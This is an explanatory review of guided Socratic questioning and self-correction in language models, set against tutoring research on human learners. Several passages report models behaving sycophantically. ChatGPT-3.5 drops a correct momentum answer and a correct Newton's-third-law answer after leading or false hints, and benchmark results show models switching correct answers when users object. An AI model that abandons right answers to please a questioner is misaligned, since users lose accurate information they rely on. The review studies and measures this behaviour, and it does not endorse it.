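# Guided questioning and self-correction in language models

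## What is guided questioning, and what would count as a model correcting itself?

Guided questioning means asking a series of questions that lead someone to find and repair a mistake, without stating the correction. Teachers also call it Socratic questioning. In a dialogue Plato wrote in about 385 BCE, Socrates asks an uneducated boy how to double the area of a square. The boy proposes doubling the length of each side, which would quadruple the area. Socrates keeps asking questions until the boy sees that the new square needs sides as long as the old square's diagonal. The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* recounts a centuries-old debate over whether a learner in that position retrieves knowledge that was already there or generates it.

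People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same kind of questions, and the models often change their answers. When the new answer is right, the model may have found its own mistake, or it may have followed hints in the questions about which answer the questioner wanted. The difference matters most when the questioner doesn't already know the answer.

### Two dialogues about motion

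Gregorcic and Pendrill (2023), in *ChatGPT and the frustrated Socrates*, tried guided questioning on ChatGPT in late 2022, a few weeks after its release. They asked for the acceleration of a thrown teddy bear at the highest point of its flight. The answer is 9.8 metres per second squared downward, because gravity is still changing the bear's velocity even at the instant when the bear is at rest. ChatGPT's first reply (reprinted in dos Santos, 2023, *Enhancing Physics Learning with ChatGPT, Bing Chat, and Bard as Agents-to-Think-With*) gave the right figure but then explained that the bear experienced "no net force" at that point, which would mean it had no acceleration. Gregorcic and Pendrill asked questions meant to resolve such contradictions, "but with little success", and ChatGPT kept giving confident, wrong replies.

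Gregorcic, Polverini and Sarlah (2024), in *ChatGPT as a tool for honing teachers' Socratic dialogue skills*, returned to the teddy bear question with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. GPT-4 answered correctly in all ten separate chats, so they looked for a harder question. In their new question, a girl drops a bouncy ball, which hits the ground and returns to the height it fell from, and the task is to describe the graph of its velocity against time.

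If upward velocity is positive, the velocity graph starts at zero and slopes down in a straight line while the ball falls. At the bounce it jumps from its lowest value to its highest. It then slopes down at the same rate as before, because gravity still pulls the same way, and reaches zero when the ball is back at the top. GPT-4 described most of this correctly but gave the line after the bounce a positive slope, although it had just written that the velocity decreases on the way up.

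In their first question, the researchers quoted the claim about the positive slope, pointed out that the velocity would then never become zero, and asked how the ball could have zero velocity at its highest point. They gave GPT-4 a lot of help by identifying the phase of the motion and the property it got wrong, and by explaining why it was wrong. They also nearly gave away the answer, since a sloping line that does not go up must go down. GPT-4 replied "You're correct to point out the inconsistency" and changed the slope to negative.

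Next they asked how the slopes of the descent and the ascent compare. Nothing in the question hinted at a mistake or at the answer the researchers expected. GPT-4 wrote that the two slopes have the same size and opposite signs, so the error returned one turn after the correction.

The researchers then asked how this fitted with the earlier description of the ascent. The question implied that two statements conflicted and indicated where, but not which one was wrong. But the conversation already contained the corrected version, which the researchers had not challenged. GPT-4 returned to that version and correctly explained that both slopes are negative.

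Gregorcic and colleagues compare this to the behaviour of students, who often have to meet a difficult idea several times before they master it. The error disappeared on the two turns where the question signalled a problem and returned on the turn where it did not, which we would also expect if the model were fitting its answers to the questions. A single conversation is not enough to decide between these explanations.

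### The trainee teachers

The researchers had already tried the exercise in April 2023 with 17 trainee teachers of physics and mathematics at one Swedish and one Slovenian university. Each trainee had to find one question that ChatGPT-3.5, the free version at the time, answered correctly and one it answered wrongly, and then use guiding questions to improve the wrong answer. Of the 27 dialogues reported, 21 began from a wrong answer and took eight prompts on average. The trainees considered 16 of these 21 successful and gave up on the other five.

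The model's apparently good score of 16 out of 21, or 76 per cent, could owe a lot to the questioner, as two of the published dialogues show. In one, a trainee asked what happens to a pure tone of fixed wavelength when the tube it travels through changes length, and ChatGPT answered that the pitch would change. The trainee asked how the frequency could change if the wavelength was fixed, and ChatGPT withdrew the claim. The trainee called ChatGPT "a great student" for needing only one question.

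The other dialogue concerned a cat that jumps at a bird on a branch seven metres up. ChatGPT calculated that the cat could reach 7.3 metres but concluded that it would miss the bird. Two more questions did not change this answer. Finally, the trainee asked whether the cat would catch the bird assuming that any jump higher than the branch succeeds, a question that contains the answer. ChatGPT agreed that it would, and the trainee noted that it "got the correct answer".

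The trainees chose the problems, decided what counted as success, and could continue until they were satisfied. A more serious weakness is that nobody in the pilot questioned right answers in the same way to see whether ChatGPT would keep them. Six dialogues started from a right answer, but in those the trainees only asked ChatGPT to elaborate. A model that abandons any answer under questioning could therefore have done as well in this pilot as a model that checks its work.

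Two conversations that Gregorcic and colleagues had with ChatGPT-3.5 in February 2024 suggest that the worry is real. In one, they asked which of two objects with equal kinetic energy and different masses has more momentum. The heavier one does, because momentum equals √(2*mE*), where *m* is the mass and *E* the kinetic energy. ChatGPT chose the heavier object, though its reasoning was shaky. The researchers then asked whether the heavier object's lower velocity wouldn't give it less momentum. ChatGPT replied, "You're absolutely correct," and switched to the lighter one.

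The other conversation was about a small car pushing a broken-down truck. By Newton's third law, the two vehicles push on each other equally hard, but the researchers needed 21 prompts to get ChatGPT to give that answer. To test whether the correction would last, they suggested in a question that the truck's dead engine invalidated the answer. ChatGPT then said that the car pushes harder, a result the researchers called "disheartening". Two conversations are too few to show how often this happens, but in both of them a question with a false hint overturned a right answer as easily as earlier questions had overturned wrong ones.

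### What self-correction means

Researchers use the term "self-correction" loosely. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies the strict case, called intrinsic self-correction: a model revises its answer using only its own capabilities, with no new information about whether or where the answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the wider usage, in which a model produces a response, something produces feedback on it, and a model then refines the response. The feedback may come from the model itself. It may also draw on an external signal, which is information from outside the model that bears on correctness, such as a program's output, a proof checker's verdict, a web search, the known answer or a person's comments.

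Questions from someone who knows the subject are also an external signal, even if they never state a fact. The trainees could tell which answers were wrong, and each further question was evidence that the last reply had not satisfied them. The corrected slope for the bouncing ball therefore does not count as intrinsic self-correction, even if the physics in the reply is good.

The same goes for a question with as little content as "Are you sure?". If someone asks it in the same words after every answer, it carries no information about correctness, and any correction that follows is due to the model or to luck. If they ask it only after wrong answers, it tells the model that the answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues object to several earlier studies on similar grounds. Those studies used the known answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer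 to a wrong one.

Correcting an error also involves three separable tasks. In the ideal case that Huang and colleagues describe, a model recognises that there may be a mistake, revisits the problem and corrects the error. For the bouncing ball, the model would have to notice that something in the description is wrong, locate the fault in the slope of the ascent (a step called error localisation), and repair it by making the slope negative. With their first question, the researchers did the first two tasks for GPT-4 and much of the third.

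### Four kinds of question

Questions differ in how much of this work they take over. The table orders four kinds by how much they reveal.

| Kind of question | Example | What it reveals | What remains for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free challenge | "Are you sure?" | At most, that the questioner has doubts | Noticing, locating and repairing the error |
| Pointer to a step | "Why did you square both sides?" | Where the questioner suspects a fault | Judging whether the step is wrong, and repairing it |
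| Question that exposes a contradiction | How can the frequency change if the wavelength is fixed? | Where the answer fails, and why | Repairing the error |
| Question that suggests the answer | "I think the answer should be X. What do you think?" | The answer the questioner expects | Accepting or rejecting the suggestion |

The content-free challenge and the suggested answer in the table come from *Ask Again, Then Fail* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which modelled its follow-up questions on classroom practice. The paper also used a blunter challenge, "I don't agree with you. Think again." This is still content-free because it does not say what is wrong or what would be right. A leading question is one whose wording reveals where the error lies or which answer the questioner expects, so pointers, contradictions and suggestions all count. Xie and colleagues use the term only for questions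 that suggest an answer, and in their experiments the suggested answer was always wrong.

One short sentence can move a question from one end of the scale to the other. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models change factual answers when a user objects. It compares one of the benchmark's challenges, "I think you are wrong are you sure?", with a version that begins "I think the answer is" and gives a specific answer. Both sound like ordinary pushback, but only the second gives the model an answer to copy.

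How much a question gives away also depends on the problem. If there are only two possible answers, just saying "I don't agree" to one identifies the other. The slope of the bouncing ball was nearly such a case.

A pointer can direct the model to the wrong step. In the momentum conversation, ChatGPT-3.5 squared both sides of an equation, which was valid but unnecessary, and then made an error in the next line. When Gregorcic and colleagues asked why it had squared both sides, ChatGPT apologised for the squaring, dropped it, and made a new error further down. It never mentioned the original error. A model checking for that error would have had a good chance of finding it, because it was only one line below the squaring.

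Teachers have reasons to prefer questions that expose a contradiction. According to *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (2025), a student who discovers and fixes a misconception unaided is more likely to keep the corrected belief. Research on human tutoring has tested whether questioning has this effect. GPT-4 kept its corrected answer about the slope for one turn.

### Four outcomes

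An answer is either right or wrong before the questioning, and either right or wrong after it.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | Kept | Caved |
| **Wrong at first** | Corrected | Still wrong |

The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the caving rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. The two rates have different denominators, so one cannot substitute for the other. The pilot with the trainees gives a correction rate of 76 per cent, as judged by the trainees themselves, but no caving rate. Xie and colleagues questioned ChatGPT only after right answers, so their experiments give only a caving rate.

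What questioning does to accuracy overall depends on both rates and on how good the model was to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, writes the change as

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

where *a* is the accuracy before questioning, *c* the correction rate and *k* the caving rate. The first term is what questioning gains on wrong answers and the second is what it loses on right ones. Questioning raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), because a model that is usually right has few answers to repair and many to lose.

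In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, answered 131 of 200 mathematics and reasoning questions correctly at first and 132 after being asked "Are you sure?" The total barely changed because ten wrong answers became right and nine right answers became wrong. The correction rate was therefore 14 per cent (10 of 69) and the caving rate 7 per cent (9 of 131). At these rates, the break-even accuracy is about 68 per cent, just above the model's initial 65.5 per cent.

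The formula also shows how little we can conclude from the pilot's 76 per cent alone. If the trainees' style of questioning had turned right answers wrong at the same rate as it turned wrong answers right, it would have lowered accuracy on any set of problems where ChatGPT got more than half right at first.

Researchers disagree about what to call cases where a model corrects its answer. SycEval counts every change in correctness after a user's objection as sycophancy, "progressive" if the answer improves and "regressive" if it gets worse. *PARROT* (2025) puts SycEval's overall rate of sycophancy near 58 per cent, with most of the changes progressive. So most of what SycEval reports as sycophancy is what physics teachers reported as successful Socratic dialogue. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the shared label because it covers both a model that yields to pressure without new evidence and one that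 corrects itself after a valid challenge. The criticism is fair, but a new label alone would not separate the two, because the score records only whether the answer was right before and after the objection.

### Error detection or compliance

A corrected answer has two main explanations. The error-detection hypothesis is that the question prompts the model to check its reasoning, and the model changes its answer because it finds a fault. The compliance hypothesis is that the model changes its answer because the question signals that the questioner expects a different one.

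Compliance is a case of conformity, which means changing an answer toward the one another party asserts or seems to expect, whether or not that answer is right. Conformity toward the user is called sycophancy. Neither term has to imply a wish to please. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, use "conformity" only for measurable patterns of revision. Their findings support this usage, since models also move toward a wrong answer that appears in the text with no speaker attached.

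If the first answer is wrong and the questioner knows the right one, a model will end up at the right answer whether it detects its error or just goes along with the questioner. The wording of the reply is not much help in telling the two apart. GPT-4 opened with "You're correct" when it gave up a wrong slope, and ChatGPT-3.5 opened with nearly the same words when it gave up the right answer about momentum.

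If models detect errors when questioned, they should mostly keep their right answers, and they should keep a sound step even when a question wrongly suggests it is mistaken. If they are complying with the questioner, they should abandon right answers about as readily as wrong ones. Testing these hypotheses properly requires controls, such as a comparison group that gets the same information as a plain statement rather than as a question.

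Compliance alone cannot explain how a model responds to guided questioning. According to the University of Cambridge, the education researchers Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides put GPT-4 through a version of Socrates' lesson and tried to lead it into the boy's mistake, but it resisted. In the same conversation, it stuck to an algebraic solution when they complained that the result was only approximate. It changed course under social pressure, producing the geometrical solution after they said they were disappointed not to get an "elegant and exact" answer.

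A third possibility, between the two hypotheses, is that the model solves the problem again at any sign of trouble. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) had seven models play students who had given a particular wrong answer. The teacher then either addressed the misconception behind that answer, addressed a different misconception, or only said that the answer was wrong. On arithmetic problems, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, moved to the right answer in 96, 94 and 93 per cent of cases respectively. The content of the feedback mattered somewhat more for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which did so in 73, 68 and 59 per cent.

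The teacher noticed that the answer was wrong, and the models repaired it using information they already had, without anyone needing to locate the mistake. They were not copying the answer, because a remark about the wrong misconception does not contain it. They also do not seem to have found the mistake themselves, since it made so little difference whether the teacher had identified it. The models were role-playing a mistake the experimenters had assigned, so they may behave differently with their own errors. The result is still a problem for teacher training, because a trainee who practises on such a chatbot can misdiagnose the simulated student's mistake and still see the student recover.

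## Does questioning help human learners correct themselves, or only lead them to the answer?

A student who reaches the right answer after ten questions from a tutor may have understood the mistake or only pieced the answer together from the hints. Researchers can find out which by giving the student new problems without the tutor. They have run experiments on tutoring since the 1970s, often using software as the tutor because it can cover the same points with every student.

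### How a dialogue tutor works

AutoTutor is a program that holds conversations with students about subjects such as physics and computer literacy. Its developers at the University of Memphis began work on it in 1997 and modelled it on ordinary human tutors. *AutoTutor and Family* (Nye, Graesser and Hu, 2014) describes the roughly 100 hours of tutoring behind the design. Some tutors were graduate students helping undergraduates with research methods, and others were high school students teaching algebra to seventh-graders.

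These tutors usually followed five steps. The tutor asks a question, the student tries to answer, the tutor gives brief feedback, the two improve the answer together, and the tutor checks whether the student understands. Classroom exchanges normally stop after the feedback.

*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a tutor who asks what a *t* test is for. The test is a statistical comparison of two averages, but the student replies that it tests "whether a mean is significant". The tutor says "Sorta" and asks a series of narrower questions, such as whether the test needs one group or two. At the end the tutor asks whether the student now understands. Students almost always say yes, but this answer is unreliable because they are poor judges of their own understanding. Many later versions of AutoTutor drop this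 final question or replace it with questions that test what the student knows.

For each main question, AutoTutor stores two to ten expectations, which are statements that a complete answer should contain, and up to five misconceptions, which are wrong statements that students often make. The program compares the student's words with both lists. One of its methods, latent semantic analysis, represents each text as a vector in a space with many dimensions, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are, from near 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the student's contributions are similar enough to an expectation, the program counts it as covered.

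When an expectation is missing, AutoTutor tries to draw it out with moves that give away more and more. It starts with a pump, such as "Anything else?", which only asks the student to continue. Next, it gives a hint, which directs the student to the missing idea, and then a prompt, which asks for a single missing word. If the prompt fails too, AutoTutor states the point itself, which is called an assertion. The sequence stops as soon as the student supplies the expectation.

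In one published dialogue, the student has to explain what happens to a boy's keys when he lets go of them in a free-falling elevator. The student first answers that the keys hover where they are. After a pump, the student mentions velocity. The program then gives a hint about acceleration, but the student asks what acceleration is, so the program defines it and repeats the hint. The student then explains that the keys and the elevator have the same acceleration. The program gets the missing direction with a prompt that allows almost no answer except "downward".

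By the end of such a dialogue, the transcript contains every expected point, whether the student or the program supplied it, so the final answer is poor evidence of what the student understands. The amount of help the program had to give is a better measure. According to Nye and colleagues, strong students could often supply a point after a pump or a hint, while weaker ones needed prompts or had to be told the answer. The trainee teachers who questioned ChatGPT in 2023 counted a dialogue as a success whether ChatGPT had needed a little help or a lot.

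The human tutors in the original sessions seldom told students that they had a particular misconception. Instead, they usually gave a hint, asked a leading question or stated the right answer. A student could therefore reach a correct explanation without learning which earlier belief was wrong. AutoTutor corrects misconceptions when it recognises them, but its designers gave priority to building up a right answer, partly because even experts struggle to predict what students will get wrong. In the terms used for models, this tutoring mostly repairs errors without localising them.

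AutoTutor still seems to help students learn. Students who used it gained on average about 0.8 standard deviations more than students who read textbooks or similar material for the same length of time, enough to move an average student to about the 79th percentile. But the readers did not necessarily get the same information. VanLehn and colleagues point out that different authors wrote the tutor's material and the textbook in the early studies, and that AutoTutor's advantage shrank when researchers removed textbook passages that had no counterpart in the tutor. To attribute the gain to the questions, we need a content-matched control, a group that receives the same information in another form.

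### Asking compared with telling

Rosé, Moore and colleagues (2001), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring*, had one tutor teach basic electricity to 20 undergraduates over a typed chat. The tutor tried to get the Socratic group to produce the information themselves. She explained the material to the didactic group first and then asked about it, with about 70 per cent as many open-ended questions as she asked the Socratic group. Both groups answered questions, so the experiment compared more questioning with less.

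A typical mistake was to look for a voltage across a closed switch, where there is none. In the published Socratic dialogue, the student says the switch is a source of electricity. The tutor asks whether it causes electricity to flow or merely lets current from the source pass through. The wording favours the second option, and the student drops the claim. The student's next three replies are all "no", the answer each question invites. So far, we can't tell whether the student is reasoning or just agreeing. But the student then proposes a new and correct place to connect the meter, which the tutor had not mentioned.

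In the didactic dialogue, the tutor explains that voltage appears across a battery or a light bulb and asks where to put the leads. The student picks the light bulb, calling it "my only source", and the tutor says "Right", although a light bulb is not a source in the sense the lesson used. The student got the correct answer from the explanation but kept a wrong idea that the tutor did not correct.

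On a test of 47 rules about electricity, the Socratic group's average score rose from 10.4 to 27.5 and the didactic group's from 14.3 to 25.5. This was a trend in favour of questioning (*p* just under 0.1), but by chance the Socratic group also had stronger students. They averaged 1161 on the SAT, the American college admissions test, against 961 in the didactic group. The researchers had SAT scores for 17 of the students, and after controlling for these scores they found no significant difference (*p* above 0.20).

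Rosé and colleagues still favour the Socratic style, partly because more students improved in the Socratic group than in the didactic group on all 47 rules. That would be extremely unlikely by chance if each rule were an independent trial. But the same 20 students produced all 47 comparisons, so a few quick learners in one group could have skewed most of them.

Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, changed tutors' behavior more sharply. Eleven tutors each taught one eighth-grade student, using a text of 86 sentences about the heart and circulation. A week later, each tutor taught a different student. This time the researchers told the tutors to prompt the student instead of giving explanations and feedback, and gave them a list of prompts that didn't mention the subject matter, such as "What's going on here?" The tutors' explanations fell from an average of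 327 statements per session to seven, and the students' statements rose from 206 to 375.

The two groups learned roughly the same amount. The test had four categories of question, running roughly from easy to hard. Students who received explanations scored 64, 45, 35 and 31 per cent on them, and students who received prompts scored 65, 46, 33 and 41 per cent. None of the differences was significant, though with 11 students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The tutors also did the prompting session second every time, after they had already taught the text once.

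Only about 27 per cent of the tutors' prompts were content-free, so it would be a mistake to conclude that content-free prompts can replace explanations. The rest had content, as in "What does blood do?", and included hints and leading questions. Tutors who had just agreed not to explain anything began leading the student, apparently without much effort.

The detailed scores suggest that the two groups learned different things. In the first set of sessions, nine tutors happened to state the answers to some test questions. Their students earned 75 per cent of the points on those questions, while the prompted students, who had not heard the answers, earned 44 per cent. Since the overall scores were so close, Chi and colleagues reason that the prompted students must have done better on the questions whose answers the tutors had not stated.

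They also looked at students' remarks about their own understanding. In the explanation sessions, students who made such remarks unprompted learned more, with correlations of about 0.8 for the three harder categories of question. Remarks made in response to a tutor's question, such as "Are you following?", did not correlate with learning. The unprompted remarks may only have been a sign of an able student. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that students check their understanding when asked to, and the same worry applies to asking a model "Are you sure?"

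An experiment published in 1994 by Chi and other colleagues is better evidence that content-free questions can help. One tutor used mostly content-free prompts with 14 students who were reading almost the same text about circulation, while ten others read the text twice. The prompted students scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the test, and the differences were larger on the harder questions. However, the prompts asked students to explain what they had just read and did not cast doubt on an answer they had given.

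### Seven experiments with matched content

VanLehn and colleagues made the most careful comparison of questions and statements, in seven experiments on learning physics. In all but the second, every student who worked through the material got the same kind of problem. In one problem, a light car collides head-on with a massive truck, and students had to say which vehicle experiences the greater force. The forces are equal, by the same law that ChatGPT-3.5 struggled to apply to a car pushing a truck.

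In most conditions, students first wrote a short essay answering the problem. They then went through its possible flaws, either in a dialogue or by reading, and finally saw a model answer. The dialogue partner was a human tutor, a physics version of AutoTutor, or another program, Why2-Atlas. For instance, if a student doubted that the car exerts any force on the truck, Why2-Atlas asked whether the car could dent the truck.

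The researchers rewrote Why2-Atlas's lines of questioning as short lessons so that the text would match the dialogue. For example, they replaced a question about which direction gravity pulls on a pumpkin with a statement that gravity pulls it downward. Readers received a lesson for every flaw the researchers had anticipated, whether or not their essay contained it, and then corrected the essay themselves.

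In the first experiment, 86 students who had taken or were taking college physics completed the training. Adjusted for pretest scores, the average on the multiple-choice test was 77 per cent for students with human tutors, 78 per cent for those using Why2-Atlas, 76 per cent for those using AutoTutor and 79 per cent for those who read the text. The differences were not significant, but the readers had worked for about one hour and the others for two or three. VanLehn and colleagues had expected the human tutors to do best, and ran six more experiments to find out why they had not.

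| Experiments | Students | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Had studied college physics | Written for such students | Dialogue and matched text about equal |
| 2 | Had studied college physics | AutoTutor or a textbook on the same topics | AutoTutor better; textbook no better than no teaching |
| 4 | Novices | Written for students with college physics | Human tutors better than matched text |
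| 5 | Novices | A shorter, easier version of the same | About equal overall; human tutors better for the weakest students |
| 6 and 7 | Novices | Written for novices | Dialogue and matched text about equal |

The third experiment tested whether questioning had benefits that an immediate test would miss. The researchers tested the students again a week later and included problems unlike the ones they had practised. AutoTutor's students scored slightly higher on most measures, but no single difference was significant.

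The result was different when novices studied material that was too hard for them. In the fourth experiment, students who typed to a human tutor outscored the readers by 0.80 standard deviations, and students who spoke to the tutor outscored the readers by 1.64. This may be because the text left gaps that only a better-prepared student could fill. For example, a student who knows the equation *F* = *ma* can work out why zero net force means zero acceleration, but a novice who doesn't know the equation needs someone to ask.

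VanLehn and colleagues conclude that dialogue helps when the material is too hard for students to handle alone but not too hard for them to handle with support. This conclusion fits all seven experiments, though they reached it after seeing the results. It also doesn't establish what the dialogue contributed. Students in a dialogue have to respond to every question, which may keep their attention from wandering as it can during reading. They may also remember a step in an argument better when they produce it than when they read it.

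The large effects in the fourth experiment could come partly from extra information the human tutors gave their students, rather than from questioning. The researchers acknowledge that tutors may have explained ideas the text left unexplained, such as analysing horizontal and vertical motion separately. The reliable advantages over matched text came almost entirely from human tutors, whose content the researchers could control least. The two programs, whose content they could control much better, beat the matched text significantly on only one test, a fill-in-the-blanks exercise for Why2-Atlas's students.

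Attempting an answer may matter more than the dialogue that follows. In the earlier studies that VanLehn and colleagues review, tutoring usually beat reading or listening to a lecture, but not when the comparison students also answered questions or solved problems. However, one group in the sixth experiment only read the matched text and wrote no essays, yet learned as much as everyone else.

Reviews also suggest that sophisticated dialogue adds less than people once thought. Many researchers believed that human tutoring raised scores by two standard deviations compared with no tutoring. VanLehn's 2011 review put the figure at 0.79, and found 0.76 for intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that respond to each step of a student's work. A 2016 review of 50 evaluations of such systems, by James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher, found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional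 teaching. The gains were much larger on tests that researchers had written to fit the teaching than on standardised tests.

LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* is named for the idea that learning stops improving once teaching is interactive enough. In one physics study it describes, human tutors raised scores by 1.31 standard deviations over ordinary homework and a computer tutor raised them by 1.01, but the difference between the two was not reliable. Both also taught a problem-solving method that the homework group may never have seen, so here too the gains over homework may reflect the content taught rather than the interaction.

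### A language model as the tutor

Language models can now generate the questions, so no one has to write them in advance. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested a tutor that works this way on 400 adults, randomly assigned to four groups. The adults practised writing equations for problems about fences. In one problem, 500 feet of fencing surround a rectangular yard, except for a 10-foot gate on one side, so the equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

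After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also read a general explanation. A third read the general explanation and, after an error, a few sentences from a language model about what they had done wrong. The fourth group talked with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model. The researchers gave the model the correct equation and told it to withhold the answer and guide the participant with questions. If this had not worked after six replies, the model stated the answer.

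In a sample conversation about the yard, the participant begins with *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asks what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answers correctly but then removes a whole side to make room for the gate. The tutor asks whether the gate takes up the entire side or just ten feet of it, and how to write the length of the side without those ten feet. The participant then gives the correct equation. By then the tutor has located the error and described most of the correction, much as the physics teachers did for GPT-4's slope.

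The participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors in these conversations, or 64 per cent. This rate has the same limitation as the trainee teachers' results with ChatGPT, in that the tutor knew the answer. But Asher and colleagues then tested everyone without the tutor. On harder versions of the three practice problems, the questioned group earned 54 per cent of the points. The group given a general explanation earned 48 per cent, the group given a personal explanation earned 42 per cent, and the group shown only the correct equation earned 41 per cent.

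The questioned group outscored the two explanation groups by 0.24 standard deviations after adjustment for earlier scores. The evidence is weak (*p* = 0.048), though the researchers had publicly predicted no benefit, so they were unlikely to be biased towards finding one. The advantage did not extend to a problem about a fence along a river, which nobody had practised, or to a problem that combined several kinds of fence. The questioned group also spent 13.3 minutes on the practice session, compared with about seven for the other groups.

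The group with personal explanations is close to a content-matched control, since its members also heard what was wrong with their answers, but they did not get to try again. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that their tutor combined several things, including second attempts, smaller sub-questions and an encouraging tone, and that they cannot say which of them helped. They also do not know whether the other groups would have caught up with six more minutes of practice.

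Participants in the questioned group overestimated how much the questions had taught them, apparently because a conversation that ends in success feels more instructive than it is. They rated how well the session had prepared them for the test 0.52 standard deviations higher than the explanation groups did, about twice their advantage on the practised skills.

### Answering to suit the questioner

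Sometimes the question itself changes a person's answer. The best-known case comes from an experiment by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult shows a child two equal rows of counters and asks whether they have the same number, then spreads out one row and asks again. Young children often say that the longer row has more. Piaget concluded that they do not yet understand that rearranging things does not change how many there are.

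In 1974 Susan Rose and Marion Blank left out the first question and asked six-year-olds only once, after moving the counters. The children were more likely to give the right answer this way, according to a teaching handout from ShortCutsTV (2017). Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant ran a larger comparison in 1984, and children again made fewer mistakes with a single question. When the question is repeated, a child who has just said "the same" may think the adult now wants a different answer.

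Critics of Piaget have argued that children respond to what they think the experimenter expects. In James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson's version of his task, a naughty teddy bear messes up the row, so the child has less reason to think that the adult changed it on purpose. This version can greatly improve children's accuracy, and there is a video demonstration of it in JoVE, a journal that publishes videos of experiments. Expectations don't fully explain the errors, because many young children still answer wrongly when the adult asks only once.

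Children also change their answers when nothing in the problem has changed. In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020) cite a study in which children as young as four changed more than a quarter of their answers to repeated questions and became less accurate as a result. Bonawitz and colleagues propose that the children are drawing a sensible conclusion from the adult asking again, rather than showing poor memory or guessing at random.

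They imagine a game in which a child guesses which of two cups hides a sticker. An adult who knows the answer can reply "correct", "incorrect", or something neutral such as "Is that your final guess?" Suppose that the adult says "correct" after a right guess with probability *a*, says "incorrect" after a wrong guess with probability *b*, and otherwise asks the neutral question. If the child has no reason to prefer either cup, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the guess was wrong, once the child has heard the neutral question:

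odds = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)

If the adult is equally ready to give good and bad news, *a* equals *b*, the odds are even, and the child learns nothing from the question. But adults may prefer to give good news. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, the odds are four to one that the guess was wrong. With only two cups, the child also knows which one to switch to. The child can't learn any of this from the question if the adult doesn't know where the sticker is, because the question is then equally likely after a right guess and a wrong one.

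Some evidence suggests that adults do have this preference. In a large collection of recorded conversations with children, Bonawitz and colleagues found that words such as "right" and "yes" outnumbered "wrong" and "no" by about 20 to one. But the children may have been right most of the time, so the count alone doesn't establish the preference.

The model predicts that children will switch answers more often when the adult questioning them knows the answer than when the adult doesn't. Four- and five-year-olds did so in three experiments. Forgetfulness or random guessing would not produce this difference, because neither depends on what the adult knows. The children also could not have found a mistake by checking their reasoning, because a guess about a hidden sticker involves no reasoning to check. They treated a neutral question as evidence, so a person can conform to a questioner through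 good reasoning rather than a wish to please.

Teachers can produce a similar result by making their questions easier and easier. The French mathematics educator Guy Brousseau called this the Topaze effect, after a schoolmaster in a play by Marcel Pagnol. Topaze dictates a sentence about sheep to a pupil who leaves off the plural *s*, which is silent in French. Unwilling to give the answer outright, Topaze pronounces the *s* more and more clearly, until the pupil only has to write down what he hears. The pupil then gets the sentence right without needing any grammar.

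AutoTutor's sequence from pump to prompt carries the same risk, and so did the trainee teacher's last question about the cat, which contained the answer. The teacher in these cases may sincerely believe that the student worked it out, but the task has changed from solving a problem in physics or grammar to guessing what the teacher wants to hear.

Some students seek out this easier task. In a 2004 study of school mathematics software, Ryan Baker and colleagues described students who "game the system" by clicking through the hints until the program reveals the answer, or by trying one answer after another until it accepts one. Gaming was more strongly associated with poor learning than any other off-task behaviour the researchers observed, including chatting and doing nothing. The software may still record the problem as solved.

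Chatbots have made answers even easier to get. Asher and colleagues cite several studies in which students with access to a general-purpose chatbot asked it for answers and learned less. Tutors that withhold answers prevent this, but students may then ignore them. Asher and colleagues also cite a two-year trial of the tutor Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, where the median student used it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made errors.

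### From students to models

Experiments on language models can also use the content-matched control. In the dialogue about the bouncing ball, for instance, an experimenter could give another copy of GPT-4 the physics teachers' objection to the positive slope as a plain statement. If the statement led to the right slope just as often as questioning did, the correction would be due to the information rather than the questioning.

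Testing the learner later on new problems is also useful, but the result means something different for a model. Students who have understood a mistake can use what they learned in later lessons. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, do not change during a conversation. The correction exists only as text that the model processes again for each reply, and a new conversation begins without it. If the model solves a similar problem later in the same conversation, it may be applying the earlier corrected answer.

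Teachers accept the extra time that questioning takes largely because they hope a student who works out a correction will remember it longer than one who is told it. A model retains neither kind of correction after the conversation ends, unless someone uses the dialogue to train it, so there is much less reason to spend the extra time on a model.

Models are easier to study than students in one respect, because an experimenter can return to the same first answer as often as necessary and follow it with a question, a statement or nothing. Rosé and colleagues could teach each student only once, and their two groups happened to differ by 200 points on the SAT.

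## Can a language model correct its reasoning without outside information?

A model that can correct its own reasoning should do better on a second attempt at a problem, even when nobody tells it whether the first attempt was right. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested four models this way and found that second attempts were mostly worse than first ones. Those models are several generations old, but researchers still test newer models in much the same way.

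### Answering, reviewing and answering again

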